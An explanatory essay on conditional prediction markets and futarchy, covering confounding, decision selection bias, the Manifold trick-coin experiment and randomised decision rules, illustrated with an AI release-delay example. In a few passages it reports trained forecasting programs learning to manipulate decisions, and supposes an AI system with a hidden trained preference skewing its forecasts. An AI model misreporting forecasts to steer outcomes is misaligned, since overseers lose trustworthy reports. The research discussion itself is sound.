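Political markets have the same problem. In 2024, a newsletter from the prediction-market website Manifold cited a conditional market to support choosing Gretchen Whitmer as Kamala Harris's running mate. Harris chose Tim Walz, so there was never a Harris–Whitmer election result to compare with the market price.

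Dynomight examined a 2022 market where traders bet points instead of money on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. The price was 18%. Other markets put the chance of a declaration at 5% and the overall chance of a launch at 6%. The chance of a declaration followed by a launch was therefore 0.05 × 0.18, or 0.9%, which leaves 5.1% for a launch without a declaration. Dividing that by the 95% chance of no declaration gives a 5.4% chance of a launch if NATO did not declare a no-fly zone.

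Dynomight thought the obvious reading, that a no-fly zone would make a nuclear launch more likely, was probably right. But a declaration might also have revealed that NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to take other risks, such as sending tanks, and this could explain the higher forecast. NATO did not declare a no-fly zone and nobody launched a nuclear weapon, so the 5.4% forecast for no declaration could be compared with an outcome, but the 18% forecast that might have worried NATO's leaders could not.

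### Timing, disclosure, controls and natural experiments

Statisticians who can't run experiments have ways of reducing these distortions, and several also work in markets. A developer could also make some decisions at random, or let market prices determine them, but those remedies create other problems.

The easiest precaution is to make sure the action comes before the outcome. Traders could bet on a company's share price two years from now, conditional on its dismissing the chief executive within the next month. A fall in the price then can't cause the dismissal, except through what people already expect. But confounders remain. Dynomight imagines rumours that a new owner hates the chief executive and plans to ruin the company out of spite. Dismissal would be a sign that the rumours are true, so even a terrible chief executive would look worth keeping.

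Hanson also recommends telling traders exactly when the decision will be made and using the prices from just before it, so that they don't have to worry about the decision maker learning something new in the meantime. This doesn't help with what the decision maker already knows, so he suggests either publishing that information or letting the people who have it trade.

For an AI release, this would mean publishing the test results or letting the testers bet. A developer might refuse to publish the results because they would show attackers where the model is weak. Letting the testers bet may not produce accurate prices either. In Google's internal markets, Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that members of a project's team and their friends made about 10% of the trades on it. They tended to bet on good news and did not reliably profit. Other knowledgeable employees bet against them, which helped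 correct the prices, but a small group of safety testers might have no informed colleagues to bet against them.

Another remedy is to add the confounder to the condition. In the release example, this would take four markets, one for each combination of test result and decision. Their prices would be 30% and 50% for releases with a problem, and 2% and 5% for the rest. Averaging the prices for each decision, weighted by how common problems are, gives 10.4% and 18.5%, the correct causal probabilities.

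This works because the example has only one confounder and everyone knows what it is. Anders_H points out that traders may disagree about what the confounders are, and that expert opinion may change while the market is open. Each yes-or-no confounder also doubles the number of markets, so ten confounders and two options would require 2,048, and all but one would return the stakes. Even with four markets, the one on undelayed releases with a serious problem would pay out in only 3% of cases, so few people would bother to study it. A commenter replied that far fewer markets might be enough if most of the factors don't influence one another directly, though he wasn't sure how to ask traders for the right quantities.

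Controlling for the wrong factor can also cause errors. Dynomight warns that one must control for every factor that influences both the decision and the outcome, but not for anything the decision affects. For example, if a delay prevents incidents by giving engineers time to repair a fault, a market that also conditions on whether they repaired it will hide most of the delay's benefit.

A *natural experiment* uses a situation in which the decision is more or less random. Hanson has proposed election markets that count only if the vote is almost tied, since trivial events then determine the winner. In a 2007 paper, Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz used both prediction markets and close elections to study how political parties affect the economy. Dynomight objects that the closeness of a result may have its own effects. If one candidate would stir up riots after a narrow defeat, a market limited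 to close elections could make the other candidate look dangerous, even if she would be the better president after a clear win.

The nearest equivalent for AI would be a fixed test score above which the developer must delay release. Models just above and just below that threshold should be almost equally risky, so any difference in their incident rates would mostly be due to the delay. But few models will score that close to the threshold, and the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of delaying a model that scores far above it.

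## Does the gap close if the market itself makes the decision?

Conditional prices mislead in the release example because the developer bases the decision on a test result that the prices don't reflect. Futarchy would take the decision away from the developer. Someone would set a rule in advance, such as "choose whichever option has the lower predicted risk", and the closing prices would determine the choice.

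Hanson hopes that letting the market decide will remove most of the bias. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that if the distortion arises only when a decision uses information the prices lack, the remedy is to "make sure the market directly decides". The developer's habit of delaying the releases it is worried about would no longer matter. Traders who haven't seen the test result would price an incident at 10.4 cents with a delay and 18.5 cents without one. Those are the causal probabilities, so the rule would correctly require a delay.

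### What the rule has to cover

The contract's condition must be the decision itself. In a discussion of Hanson's views, a reader imagined a war with China that ruins Tesla's share price and also leads Elon Musk to leave to build drones. Tesla's shares would then look worse without Musk for a reason unrelated to firing him. Hanson's answer to a similar case was to run the market on whether the board should approve the firing, which the board controls. Likewise, a contract on "the release is delayed" would cover delays caused by a regulator or a power failure, so the condition should be limited to delays ordered under the rule.

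Whoever controls the decision must also agree to follow the prices. *No futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* defends futarchy against the charge that it gives non-causal answers, but a commenter there described a case where he couldn't get that agreement. He worried that Apple might sue him and wanted to know his chances if it did, but he had no way to commit Apple to following a market. An overseer outside an AI company has much the same problem with the company's decisions.

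Prices can also affect the outcome through attackers, who might read a high price for an incident as a sign that a model is weak and prepare for its release. The price would then influence both the decision and the outcome, so it would be a confounder.

Even if none of these problems arises, the price of the option that the market rejects is unreliable. In the release example, a delay lowers the risk whatever the tests find, so traders can be sure that the rule will order one and refund every bet on releasing without delay. The price of those bets could stay at 18.5 cents or drift to 90 cents without anyone gaining or losing money. The developer would still make the right decision, but an overseer could not learn from the two prices how much the delay had reduced the risk.

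### Two coins

Dynomight, whose earlier criticism of conditional markets concerned outside confounders, argued in 2025 that letting the market make the decision doesn't solve the problem. The argument starts with a bent coin that you think is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of landing heads. A contract that pays $1 for heads is worth 40 cents to you, because on average you expect heads 40% of the time. But if a laser scanner will measure the coin first, and the bet is void unless the scan shows at least a 50% chance of heads, the contract is worth 60 cents, because you get your money back if the coin turns out to be the 20% one.

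Suppose a market replaces the scanner, and the organiser will flip the coin only if the contract closes above 50 cents. Other traders may know more about the coin than you do, so a high closing price is some evidence that the coin is good, and the contract is worth a little more than 40 cents to you. This is true even though no outsider has a say in the decision, because what the other traders know affects both the closing price and your chance of winning, and you have to bid before you learn it.

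A second example shows that this can put the wrong option on top. The organiser offers contracts on two coins, flips whichever has the higher closing price and refunds all bets on the other:

- Coin A lands heads 60% of the time.
- Coin B is a trick coin. There is a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails.

Anyone who had to choose now should choose A. But a buyer of B contracts can hope that the truth about B comes out before the market closes. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it and the buyer will win. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the buyer will get a refund.

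Let *q* be the chance that the organiser cancels B's market if B turns out to be the tails coin, and assume that the organiser always flips B if it is the heads coin. A buyer who pays *p* dollars gains 1 − *p* with probability 0.59. He loses *p* only if B is the tails coin and the organiser flips it anyway, which has probability 0.41 × (1 − *q*). He breaks even when:

0.59 × (1 − *p*) = 0.41 × (1 − *q*) × *p*

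Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41*q*)

| Chance of a refund if B is the tails coin (*q*) | Break-even price of B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 59 cents |
| 4% | 60 cents |
| 50% | 74 cents |
| 84% | 90 cents |
| 100% | $1 |

Coin A's price stays at 60 cents because nothing traders learn about B changes how A will land. B's price therefore overtakes A's once *q* exceeds about 4%. A commenter had objected that the mere possibility of better-informed traders is not enough, and that traders must be likely to detect the bad coin. He was right that a mere possibility is not enough, but when the two coins are this close, the chance of detection does not have to be very high.

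### What traders did

In 2025, Bolton Bailey turned the example into a real market on Manifold, adding a rule that everyone would learn the true nature of coin B 24 hours before closing. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter, reports that B quickly rose to about 90%. Another user created more markets on the two coins to try to correct the price, but the gap remained.

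By the formula, a price of 90 cents implies that traders saw an 84% chance of a refund if B was the tails coin. Since there was a full day to react to the news, one might have expected them to be more confident. Perhaps some doubted that enough people would log in and sell.

The traders bet play money. *Is Polymarket more accurate than Manifold at p<0.05?*, a market a student opened for an undergraduate thesis, uses Manifold as its example of a play-money site. Traders who risk nothing of value may be careless, but these traders moved the price in the direction the theory predicted.

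The experiment shows that traders will knowingly price the worse option above the better one while the market is open, but not that a market will choose the worse option, because everyone knew which coin was better by the time trading closed. Dynomight accepted that the closing prices reflected causation.

The newsletter compared Bailey's design to gerrymandering, a real weakness of elections that takes deliberate effort to exploit. It pointed out that real policies don't come with exact odds, and that their true nature doesn't usually become public on a scheduled date just before the decision. The lack of exact odds does little to defend futarchy. Exact odds make the mispricing easy to measure, but the buyer's reasoning holds as long as there is a chance of a refund. The point about timing is stronger, though scheduled revelations are quite normal for AI releases, since developers finish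 safety tests and publish the results.

A later contest on Manifold went better for futarchy. A user called Tumbles played a best-of-seven match of rock-paper-scissors against the market. He fixed his move before each round's trading began, and the market played whichever move had the highest price at closing. Contracts on that move paid out if Manifold won the whole match, and the rest were void. Manifold won 4–3. A player who picked moves at random would win such a match half the time, so the result is almost no evidence either way, and the newsletter did not treat it as a very serious test.

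### A theorem about cancelled bets

Perhaps a cleverer payment rule could make traders bid what they really believe. Dynomight offers a proof that none can.

Suppose a trader pays *x* for a contract, the market closes at price *y*, and the outcome is *z*. The organiser then pays the trader f(*x*, *y*, *z*). The function f can take any form, as long as the bet is cancelled and the trader gets *x* back whenever *y* is below a fixed threshold *c*.

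Suppose two traders give the same nonzero probability to the price closing below *c*, and the same probabilities to every combination of price and outcome at or above *c*. They disagree only about what the outcome would be if the price closed below *c*. Both would get their money back in that case, so their expected payments are identical and they will make the same bids. But their overall expectations about the outcome differ, so no one can infer those expectations from the bids.

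For example, suppose the organiser flips a coin only if its contract closes at 50 cents or more. Two traders each think there is a 50% chance of that, and that the coin would then land heads 70% of the time. If the contract closed lower, the first trader thinks a flip would land heads 10% of the time, and the second thinks 50%. Their overall probabilities of heads are therefore 40% and 60%. No payment rule of this kind can distinguish between the two traders, because the coin is never flipped in the case they disagree about.

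The first version of Dynomight's proof was wrong because it assumed only that the two traders expected the same average outcome when the bet went ahead. A reader pointed out that a payment rule could respond to more than the average, for instance by paying extra for extreme results. The corrected proof assumes that the traders agree on the whole joint distribution of prices and outcomes above the threshold. Another reader objected that futarchy usually compares two prices instead of using a fixed threshold. Dynomight replied that the proof would still hold if the threshold were uncertain.

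The proof assumes refunds, but removing them would not resolve the dispute over causation. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025), which leaves that dispute aside, proposes to do away with cancelled bets and let people trade on combinations of decisions and outcomes, such as "the organiser flips coin B and it lands heads". Such a contract pays nothing if the organiser doesn't flip B, however B would have landed. If two traders also agree about the chance of every possible price, they will value every such contract equally and can still disagree about the unflipped coin. The proof therefore works without refunds, because nobody can make a payment depend on an outcome that never happens.

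The theorem shows that a price can't always reveal what traders expect from an option overall, including in the cases where the market would reject it. This matters less for futarchy than it may seem to, because a government that wants only to pick good policies may not need to know that overall expectation. But an overseer who wants to know what would have happened under the rejected option needs traders' expectations for those cases, which the price can't always reveal.

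### Price, then information, then decision

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that B's price in Bailey's market is badly biased and that it would be a mistake to base a decision on a naive reading of it. But he says the bias arises only if new information comes out after traders set the price and before someone makes the decision. If the decision immediately follows the price, the bias disappears.

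Dynomight had anticipated this with another version, in which nobody knows when the market will close. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the market closes at once. If it is 2, the organiser announces the truth about coin B. Otherwise, trading continues. The market is therefore as likely to close before the announcement as after it. If B is trading above A, *q* is 50%, and B's break-even price is 74 cents. When the market closes without warning, the organiser flips B, the worse coin.

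Here the mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But at the same value of *q*, B would still trade above A even if B's chance of heads were 43%.

The release example can go wrong in the same way once delay has a cost. Suppose each delay costs 5% as much as an incident, and contracts pay $1 for an incident plus 5 cents for a delay. The rule picks the option with the lower price. The expected payments are:

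| | Delay | No delay |
|---|---|---|
| Serious problem (30% of releases) | 35 cents | 50 cents |
| No serious problem (70%) | 7 cents | 5 cents |
| All releases | 15.4 cents | 18.5 cents |

Delay is the better choice if the developer must decide without the test result, but a developer who has the result should delay only if it shows a problem. Suppose the result is equally likely to come out before or after the decision. A contract on delay will count only if the tests reveal a problem before the decision, so it trades at 35 cents. A contract on no delay will count if the decision comes first or the tests find nothing, so it trades at about 13 cents. A developer who had to decide before the result arrived would follow these prices and release the model on schedule, at an expected cost of 18.5 cents, compared with 15.4 cents for delay.

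Hanson's remedy is to split the choice into steps. Just before each moment when a decision is possible, a separate market would offer three options, which in the coin example are coin A, coin B and waiting. In the release example, the first two contracts would trade at their causal values of 15.4 and 18.5 cents, because no news could arrive before the decision. If the wait is short and free, a contract on waiting for the tests would trade at 14 cents, because the developer could then delay only the releases with a problem. The developer would correctly wait under this rule.

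This solves the problem in both coin markets, but it demands a lot from the organiser. Each step needs enough traders to produce a sensible price, and at most steps they will get their money back on all but one option. News must not leak while the organiser is taking the price, so *Decision Selection Bias* suggests paying more for information just before then. Hanson wrote there that theory had limits and that he hoped to run laboratory experiments.

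### The bidder who tips the decision

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, replied differently in a discussion of Dynomight's argument. He accepted that traders will overpay for an option that looks likely to lose. For example, suppose a market is choosing a cancer treatment, and one option is to cut off the patient's left leg. That is a terrible idea unless the scans show something unusual, which has a 1% chance of happening. Traders can safely bid up the option's price because they will almost certainly get their money back, and they will make a large profit if the scans do show that.

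But Soares said this reasoning fails when your own bid could make the option win. Suppose the organiser will flip a coin if its contract trades above 50 cents, and you think it has a 40% chance of heads. Paying 45 cents is reasonable, because the organiser will flip the coin only if someone else later pushes the price above 50, and that person presumably knows something you don't. Now suppose that five minutes before closing, you accidentally push the price from 40 to 51 cents. The new price is no evidence that the coin is good, because you caused the rise, so you would do better to sell. Whoever pushes an option into first place therefore has to think it is worth the price, and the final choice can be right even if the prices of the other options are wrong.

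Dynomight agreed that a trader who knows his bid is the last should bid his true belief, but worried that everyone would then wait until the final second to bid. That would defeat much of the purpose of a market, which is to let people learn from one another's bids.

Soares's claim is also too strong if news can still arrive after the decisive bid. In the version with the random closing date, suppose a trader buys B at 61 cents, pushing its price above A's. Half the time, the market closes first, and he loses 2 cents on average because B has a 59% chance of heads. The other half, the announcement comes first, and he gains 39 cents if B is the heads coin and gets a refund if it isn't, which averages 23 cents. Overall he expects to make about 10 cents, even though his bid may cause the organiser to flip a coin he believes is worse. Soares's reply therefore depends on the same condition as Hanson's,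 that no news arrives between the bid and the decision.

Others in the discussion replied that futarchy only has to rank the best option first, so the losing options don't need accurate prices. One of them argued that the market would correct itself. If too many traders bought B in the hope that others would investigate it, nobody would investigate, and it would become profitable to investigate or to switch to A. Dynomight answered that the problem arises even if all traders follow the same strategy, as long as they have different beliefs and each expects everyone's combined knowledge to be more accurate than their own.

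Ranking may be enough for a developer choosing between two options, but an overseer often needs more. Before she spends money on a delay, she may want to know whether it would cut the risk by 8 points or by half a point, and Soares himself thought that prices could not be trusted to show the size of an effect. He also raised a problem with the ranking, similar to the one Wang and Pfeiffer found with experts who have their own interests. A rich manipulator gets refunds on the options whose prices he pushed down, so better-informed traders can't take his money as they would in an ordinary prediction market.

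### The Bronze Bull

A later critic argues that the market can create a confounder even when no trick coin or outside event supplies one. Suppose someone proposes spending half a billion dollars on an enormous bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity, and building it would do slightly more harm than good. Traders think a country would approve the bull only if its economy were strong. They therefore expect a stronger economy if the market approves the bull than if it rejects it, so the market approves it.

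Suppose, for example, that contracts pay 60 cents if the economy turns out to be strong and 50 cents if it turns out to be weak, that the two outcomes are equally likely, and that building the bull lowers either payout by 1 cent. Suppose also that the bull is approved 60% of the time when the economy is strong and 40% of the time when it is weak.

| | Approve | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment given the decision | 55 cents | 54 cents |
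| Expected payment if a rule imposes the decision | 54 cents | 55 cents |

The prices are the exact reverse of the truth. The same could happen to a useful policy that looks like a sign of trouble. The critic's example is a rescue package before a feared recession. A delay to an AI release might have the same problem if traders believe a market would delay only a dangerous model.

The critic calls such a belief a superstition and compares it to a *sunspot equilibrium*, an outcome that persists only because everyone expects it. Traders with private news about the economy would even find the belief useful, because they could use it to judge which contract is likely to count and avoid tying up money in one that will be void.

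However, the critic's mathematical model assumes the link between approval and a strong economy instead of deriving it from how people trade. The link is hard to sustain when the decision depends only on prices. If the bull is ahead at the moment of decision, everyone can see that the market will approve it, so they learn nothing new about the economy from the approval. For traders to learn something from it, something must change after they bid, such as other people's bids coming in. That is Hanson's order of events again, and deciding immediately after the last price would avoid it.

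The superstition can survive in another form. Suppose traders know only that the economy has an even chance of being strong. The approval contract is worth 54 cents, and the rejection contract trades at 53 because traders believe a rejection would signal bad times. The market approves the bull every time and refunds the bets on rejection, so nobody finds out that the belief is false.

Soares's argument suggests that a trader who sees through the superstition could break this by buying rejection contracts until they cost more than 54 cents. The market would then reject the bull, and his contracts would pay 55 cents on average. He would need enough money to move the price past the threshold, and confidence that the other traders don't know something he doesn't. If they might have private news, easily pushing the bull into second place could itself be a bad sign about the economy. The critic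 says the bias is worst when knowledge is scattered and uncertain, and the replies don't refute this point. The argument does not establish that such superstitions would be common, and no market has yet tested it.

### Is this evidential decision theory?

Caspar Oesterheld argued in 2017 that futarchy implements *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action you would most like to learn you had taken, whereas *causal decision theory* recommends the action that would cause the best results.

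The two theories differ on Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers you a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. It has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take that box alone, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always find $1 million. A market on your winnings would price "takes one box" at close to $1 million and "takes both" at little more than $1,000, so anyone who followed those prices would take one box.

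The traders' own views about decision theory don't affect this. In a discussion of the question, Hanson declined to say which theory was right but argued that traders and decision makers should use the same kind of estimate. Another participant replied that a trader who accepts causal decision theory will still bid according to P(Y | X), because that is how the contract pays.

Dynomight lists Oesterheld's post among earlier discussions of "the same (similar?) point", but argues against futarchy with statistics instead of decision theory. People with high levels of vitamin D are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer and thinner. That makes the figure a poor guide to whether to take vitamin D pills, whatever one's view of Newcomb's problem.

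In the two-coin example, if you had to choose a coin now, you should choose A under both theories, since choosing B yourself is no evidence that it is the heads coin. B still traded at 90 cents because buyers were betting on a choice that others would make later, with better information. Supporters of evidential decision theory therefore have as much reason as anyone else to distrust that price.

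## Can random decisions make forecasts of rejected options honest?

If the developer decides immediately after the market's last price, late news can't distort the market. But a forecaster can still predict a bad outcome for an option so that the developer never tests it. One proposed remedy is for the developer to occasionally choose at random, so that every option has some chance of being tested.

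### How a forecaster gains by lying

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues imagine a manager who will hire one of two programmers, A or B. The market gives A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and B an 80% chance. A trader thinks B's figure is right but A's should be 70%. Traders in this market earn money by improving on the previous forecast. If the trader reports honestly, the manager hires B, and the trader earns nothing because he improved only A's forecast. If he also pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A, and the trader earns money for correcting A's forecast.

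The manager uses a *deterministic decision rule*, under which the same forecasts always lead to the same choice. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that such a rule can give even a single expert, with no earlier forecast to improve on, a reason to lie. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, retells their example, in which one option leads to a good result 50% of the time and another 25% of the time. An honest expert expects a squared penalty of 0.25 if the decision-maker takes the better option, but only 0.19 if she takes the worse one, because its result is easier to predict. (Othman and Sandholm used a logarithmic score, which gives the same ranking.) So he claims that the better option has only a 20% chance of success, and she takes the other. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule can prevent this unless it takes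 into account which outcomes she prefers.

This temptation is absent in the invented release example because the safer option is also the more predictable one. The expected penalty is 0.09 with a delay and 0.15 without one. But suppose a release has a 50% chance of an incident with a delay and a 90% chance without one. The expected penalties are then 0.25 and 0.09, so the forecaster does better if the developer releases without delay, even though an incident is much more likely.

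### Dividing the score by the chance of a test

Chen and colleagues solve this with a *stochastic decision rule*, which uses the forecasts to give each option a probability and then draws one at random. Every option's probability must be above zero, a condition called *full support*. If the developer draws option *j*, she pays the forecaster his ordinary score for that option divided by φ_j, the probability of drawing it, and nothing for his other forecasts.

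Write *r_j* for his forecast about option *j*, *Y_j* for the outcome that would follow it, and *s* for any strictly proper scoring rule, one under which only the honest forecast earns the most. His expected payment is:

Σ_j φ_j × (1/φ_j) × E[*s*(*r_j*, *Y_j*)] = Σ_j E[*s*(*r_j*, *Y_j*)]

The probabilities cancel, so his expected payment is the same as if the developer could try every option and score each forecast. He therefore does best by forecasting every option honestly.

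For example, suppose the developer will delay with probability 95% and release on schedule with probability 5%. A forecaster believes the risk without a delay is 18.5% but reports 90%. If the developer always tested that forecast, the lie would add (0.90 − 0.185)², or 0.51, to his expected penalty. She tests it only when she releases on schedule, one time in 20, but the penalty is then 20 times as large, so the lie still adds 0.51 to his expected penalty.

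The developer will want φ_j to depend on the forecasts, since otherwise she would ignore what she learns from them. A forecaster can then change which option she is likely to draw, but this doesn't bring back the old temptation, because φ_j is fixed once the final forecasts are in, and the cancellation works whatever its value. If he moves φ_j from 5% to 95%, a payment for that forecast becomes 19 times as likely and a nineteenth as large. The cancellation also holds if later forecasts contain news about the outcome, so this rule would bring the trick coin's price down from 90 cents to its true value of 59.

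Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, point out that only the last trader can know φ_j when bidding. The other traders don't need to know it, as long as they trust that every option has some chance of being chosen.

All of this requires the draw to be independent of the outcome once the forecasts are fixed. If a developer draws "release on schedule", checks a private test result and draws again because she dislikes it, she breaks the link between φ_j and what happens. If she follows the draw, she assigns options at random, as in a randomised trial. The forecast that earns the most is then the causal probability, P(Y | do(X)), so randomising the decision deals with both dishonesty and confounders.

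Chen and colleagues also prove that full support is necessary. Suppose two experts disagree only about an option that the developer will certainly reject. Any set of forecasts then has the same expected payment for both experts, because they agree about every outcome she might observe. If honesty is strictly best for one, the other also does best by submitting the first expert's forecasts. No payment rule can therefore make both of them strictly prefer the truth. The impossibility theorem about cancelled bets uses a similar comparison, and random choice avoids the problem by giving every option some chance of being tried.

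The proof assumes that forecasters care only about their average payment and have no other interest in the decision. It also covers only one forecast at a time, so someone who trades repeatedly might still mislead others first and profit from their mistakes later.

### What the randomness costs

In the release example, a 5% chance of the worse option raises the incident rate from 10.4% to 0.95 × 10.4% + 0.05 × 18.5%, or 10.8%. The extra 0.4 points amount to about 40 incidents per 10,000 releases. A developer can reduce this by making the worse option rarer, but the payments then grow in proportion:

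| Chance of releasing without delay | Payments for that option multiplied by | Added incident rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1.62 points |
| 5% | 20 | 0.41 points |
| 1% | 100 | 0.08 points |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.01 points |

The amount the developer might have to pay grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest starting from a budget. If forecasters could earn at most $1,000 for an option before the payment is divided by that option's chance, and the developer can afford $20,000, she must give the option at least a 5% chance. She can give the remaining probability to the option she prefers.

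Forecasters' payouts also vary widely. Wang and Pfeiffer's version uses contracts that pay 1/φ_j dollars, where φ_j is the chance of drawing option j, and give no refunds. At φ_j = 5%, a contract on "an incident without a delay" costs 18.5 cents and pays $20 if the developer draws that option and an incident follows. This happens 0.9% of the time, so the average payout is still 18.5 cents. But a cautious trader will offer less for such an unlikely payout, which would make releasing without delay look safer than he thinks it is.

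### Simulations and a real use

Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tested a stochastic and a deterministic decision rule on simple learning programs. The programs had to identify which of two urns was the type a decision-maker wanted. Each program saw some of the balls, revised the previous program's forecast and learned from its score. Under the stochastic rule, the programs quickly learned to report accurately. Under the deterministic rule, they learned to manipulate the choice, although the decisions were still often surprisingly good. Nobody had programmed them to mislead, so a developer who trains forecasting systems on outcomes could teach them to manipulate decisions without noticing.

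*Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a forecasting project that also adopted this idea. The project set out to rate more than 6,000 published claims from the social and behavioural sciences by how likely they were to hold up in a new study, but other researchers would retest only about 250. The team worried that traders would concentrate on claims they expected someone to retest, or manipulate prices to influence the selection, so it used a decision market with a stochastic rule to prevent both. In earlier projects that retested the claims, markets had predicted 73% of 104 results correctly.

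Choosing at random does little harm in that setting, because retesting an unpromising claim only wastes some research money. Deciding at random whether to release a model can hurt people if the model needed more work.

### Rejecting 5% of proposals at random

Hanson has looked for less disruptive ways to randomize decisions. In a 2006 article, he imagined a decision-maker who rolls two dice and, if both show a one, flips a coin to decide whether to change a policy. Traders' prices for the cases decided by coin flip would then be causal estimates. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he suggests that a futarchy should randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept. He thinks this would be much less harmful than randomly adopting changes it would otherwise reject. He expects it to give good estimates of what happens when a proposal is rejected, but concedes that the estimates for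 adopted proposals could still be biased.

In the release example, the proposal is to release a model on schedule. After seeing the test results, the developer would release 6,600 of 10,000 models on schedule. Under Hanson's scheme, it delays 330 of those at random. Incidents follow 3.3% of the delayed releases, compared with 7.0% of those that stay on schedule. Because the 330 were chosen at random, the comparison is fair, and it shows that delay would roughly halve the risk even for models the developer thought were ready.

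However, an ordinary contract on "an incident after a delay" covers all 3,730 delayed models, including the 3,400 that the developer was worried about. Its price falls only from 24.2 to 22.4 cents, still far above the causal figure of 10.4. A reader asked Hanson whether the contracts would have to be conditional on the decision being random, and they would if the developer has private information. Hanson's claim works better in a futarchy that is otherwise certain to accept a proposal, because every rejection is then random.

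### Does a little randomness do anything?

The critic who devised the Bronze Bull argues that a little randomness barely weakens the link between a decision and the state of the world. If a coin decides a fraction ε of cases, the link keeps a fraction 1 − ε of its strength. In the earlier numerical version of that example, the harmful statue traded at 55 cents for approval and 54 for rejection. With a coin deciding 5% of cases, the prices would be 54.95 and 54.05, so the statue would still be approved. The coin would have to decide more than half of all cases before rejection had the higher price.

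This is correct for ordinary contracts, which give a random decision no more weight than any other. Dividing by φ_j changes the weights. Suppose the release developer makes a provisional choice after seeing the tests, then reverses 5% of its choices in each direction:

| | Price with delay | Price without delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contracts, no random reversals | 24.2 cents | 7.0 cents |
| Ordinary contracts, 5% reversed | 22.3 cents | 7.9 cents |
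| Stakes and payouts divided by φ_j, 5% reversed | 10.4 cents | 18.5 cents |

The bottom row gives the causal values exactly. Of the 3,400 models that the developer meant to delay, it releases 170 on schedule, and about 69 of those cause an incident. Each of the 170 counts 20 times, so they represent all 3,400 models and 1,385 incidents. The models it meant to release on schedule add another 465, for a total of 1,850 incidents in 10,000 releases, or 18.5%.

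Contrary to the critic's conclusion, Chen and colleagues proved that a payment scheme can both reward causal forecasts and let decision-makers act on them, if traders care only about their winnings. The developer can follow the forecasts 95% of the time and still reward honest ones.

### Forecasters with something else at stake

The critic also objects to a scheme in which contracts count only when the decision is made at random, say 1% of the time. In the other 99% of cases, traders get refunds and officials decide as they like after seeing the prices. Traders with no stake outside the market have no reason to price in how officials use it, though the critic says they will. They win or lose money only when the decision is random, and the officials' habits don't affect those cases.

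A trader who wants a particular decision may still gain by distorting prices. The critic imagines two firms competing for a government contract, where the worse firm, Pork, Inc., has more money. When the coin doesn't decide, officials pick the firm with the higher market price 80% of the time. If Pork keeps its price higher, it wins the contract this way 79.2% of the time (0.99 × 0.80). It loses its bets only when the coin selects Pork, which happens 0.5% of the time. Pork could therefore risk about 158 times the contract's value (0.792 / 0.005) before the expected loss outweighed the gain.

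Most of that figure comes from leaving the bets unscaled. If the organiser multiplied every stake by 200 to match the 0.5% chance, Pork would reach the same exposure with ordinary bets worth only 0.79 times the value of the government contract, which is what it would be willing to lose in a market that always settled. Scaling therefore makes manipulation as expensive as it would be in such a market, but does not remove the motive.

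Scaling the bets also burdens the honest traders who might correct the price, because they too need 200 times the usual money. Supporters of such schemes suggest buying insurance against the rare large payments, or running many markets at once and settling only one, so that traders can use the same money in all of them. If nobody scales the bets, the manipulator has a clear advantage.

Chen and colleagues deliberately leave such outside interests out of their model. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) addresses them for a single expert, with scoring rules that account for what the expert gains from each decision. The required payments can be large. Suppose an employee who forecasts the risk of each option receives a bonus if a model comes out on schedule, and the developer chooses the option with the lower forecast risk 95% of the time. By raising his forecast for delay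 and lowering his forecast for release on schedule, each by just over 4 points, he reverses their order and raises the chance of his bonus from 5% to 95%. His expected squared penalty rises by only 2 × 0.0405², or 0.0033. To deter him, the developer would have to set the penalty per unit of squared error above 0.9 / 0.0033, or about 270, times the bonus, even before dividing by φ_j.

If she knew about the bonus, she could offset it directly. An AI system that had acquired a preference for one decision during training would be harder to deal with, because she might not know about the preference.

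### Getting honest forecasts without a lottery

Some designs let the decision-maker always take the best option, at the price of other assumptions.

In their paper on proxy forecasting, Wang and Pfeiffer score forecasts against a *proxy*, an observable signal related to the outcome, instead of the outcome. For example, an overseer might run a private test on a model and ask forecasters to predict its result. She can then score every forecaster whether or not she releases the model. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the decision-maker's signal is correct two-thirds of the time. A forecaster who thinks an option has an 80% chance of success should therefore predict a 60% chance of a favourable signal (0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3). The decision-maker then calculates the chance of success from the forecasts.

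A decision-maker without her own signal can get one from other people. She could pay an adviser a share of her profits to reveal what he knows, or ask two peers for their signals and reward them for agreeing. Both versions, like the one that uses her own signal, assume that the signals are equally reliable and that their errors are independent. The versions that rely on other people also assume that nobody colludes. If a safety test and the forecasters all overlook the same kind of attack, their errors are not independent, and the forecasters would earn the highest score for predicting a misleading test result.

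In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends one action and predicts its outcome. The decision-maker follows the recommendation and pays the expert based on what happens. The payment is meant to make the expert honest about both the recommendation and the prediction. This is possible if the payment reflects which outcomes the decision-maker wants. Othman and Sandholm's proof did not allow for such payments.

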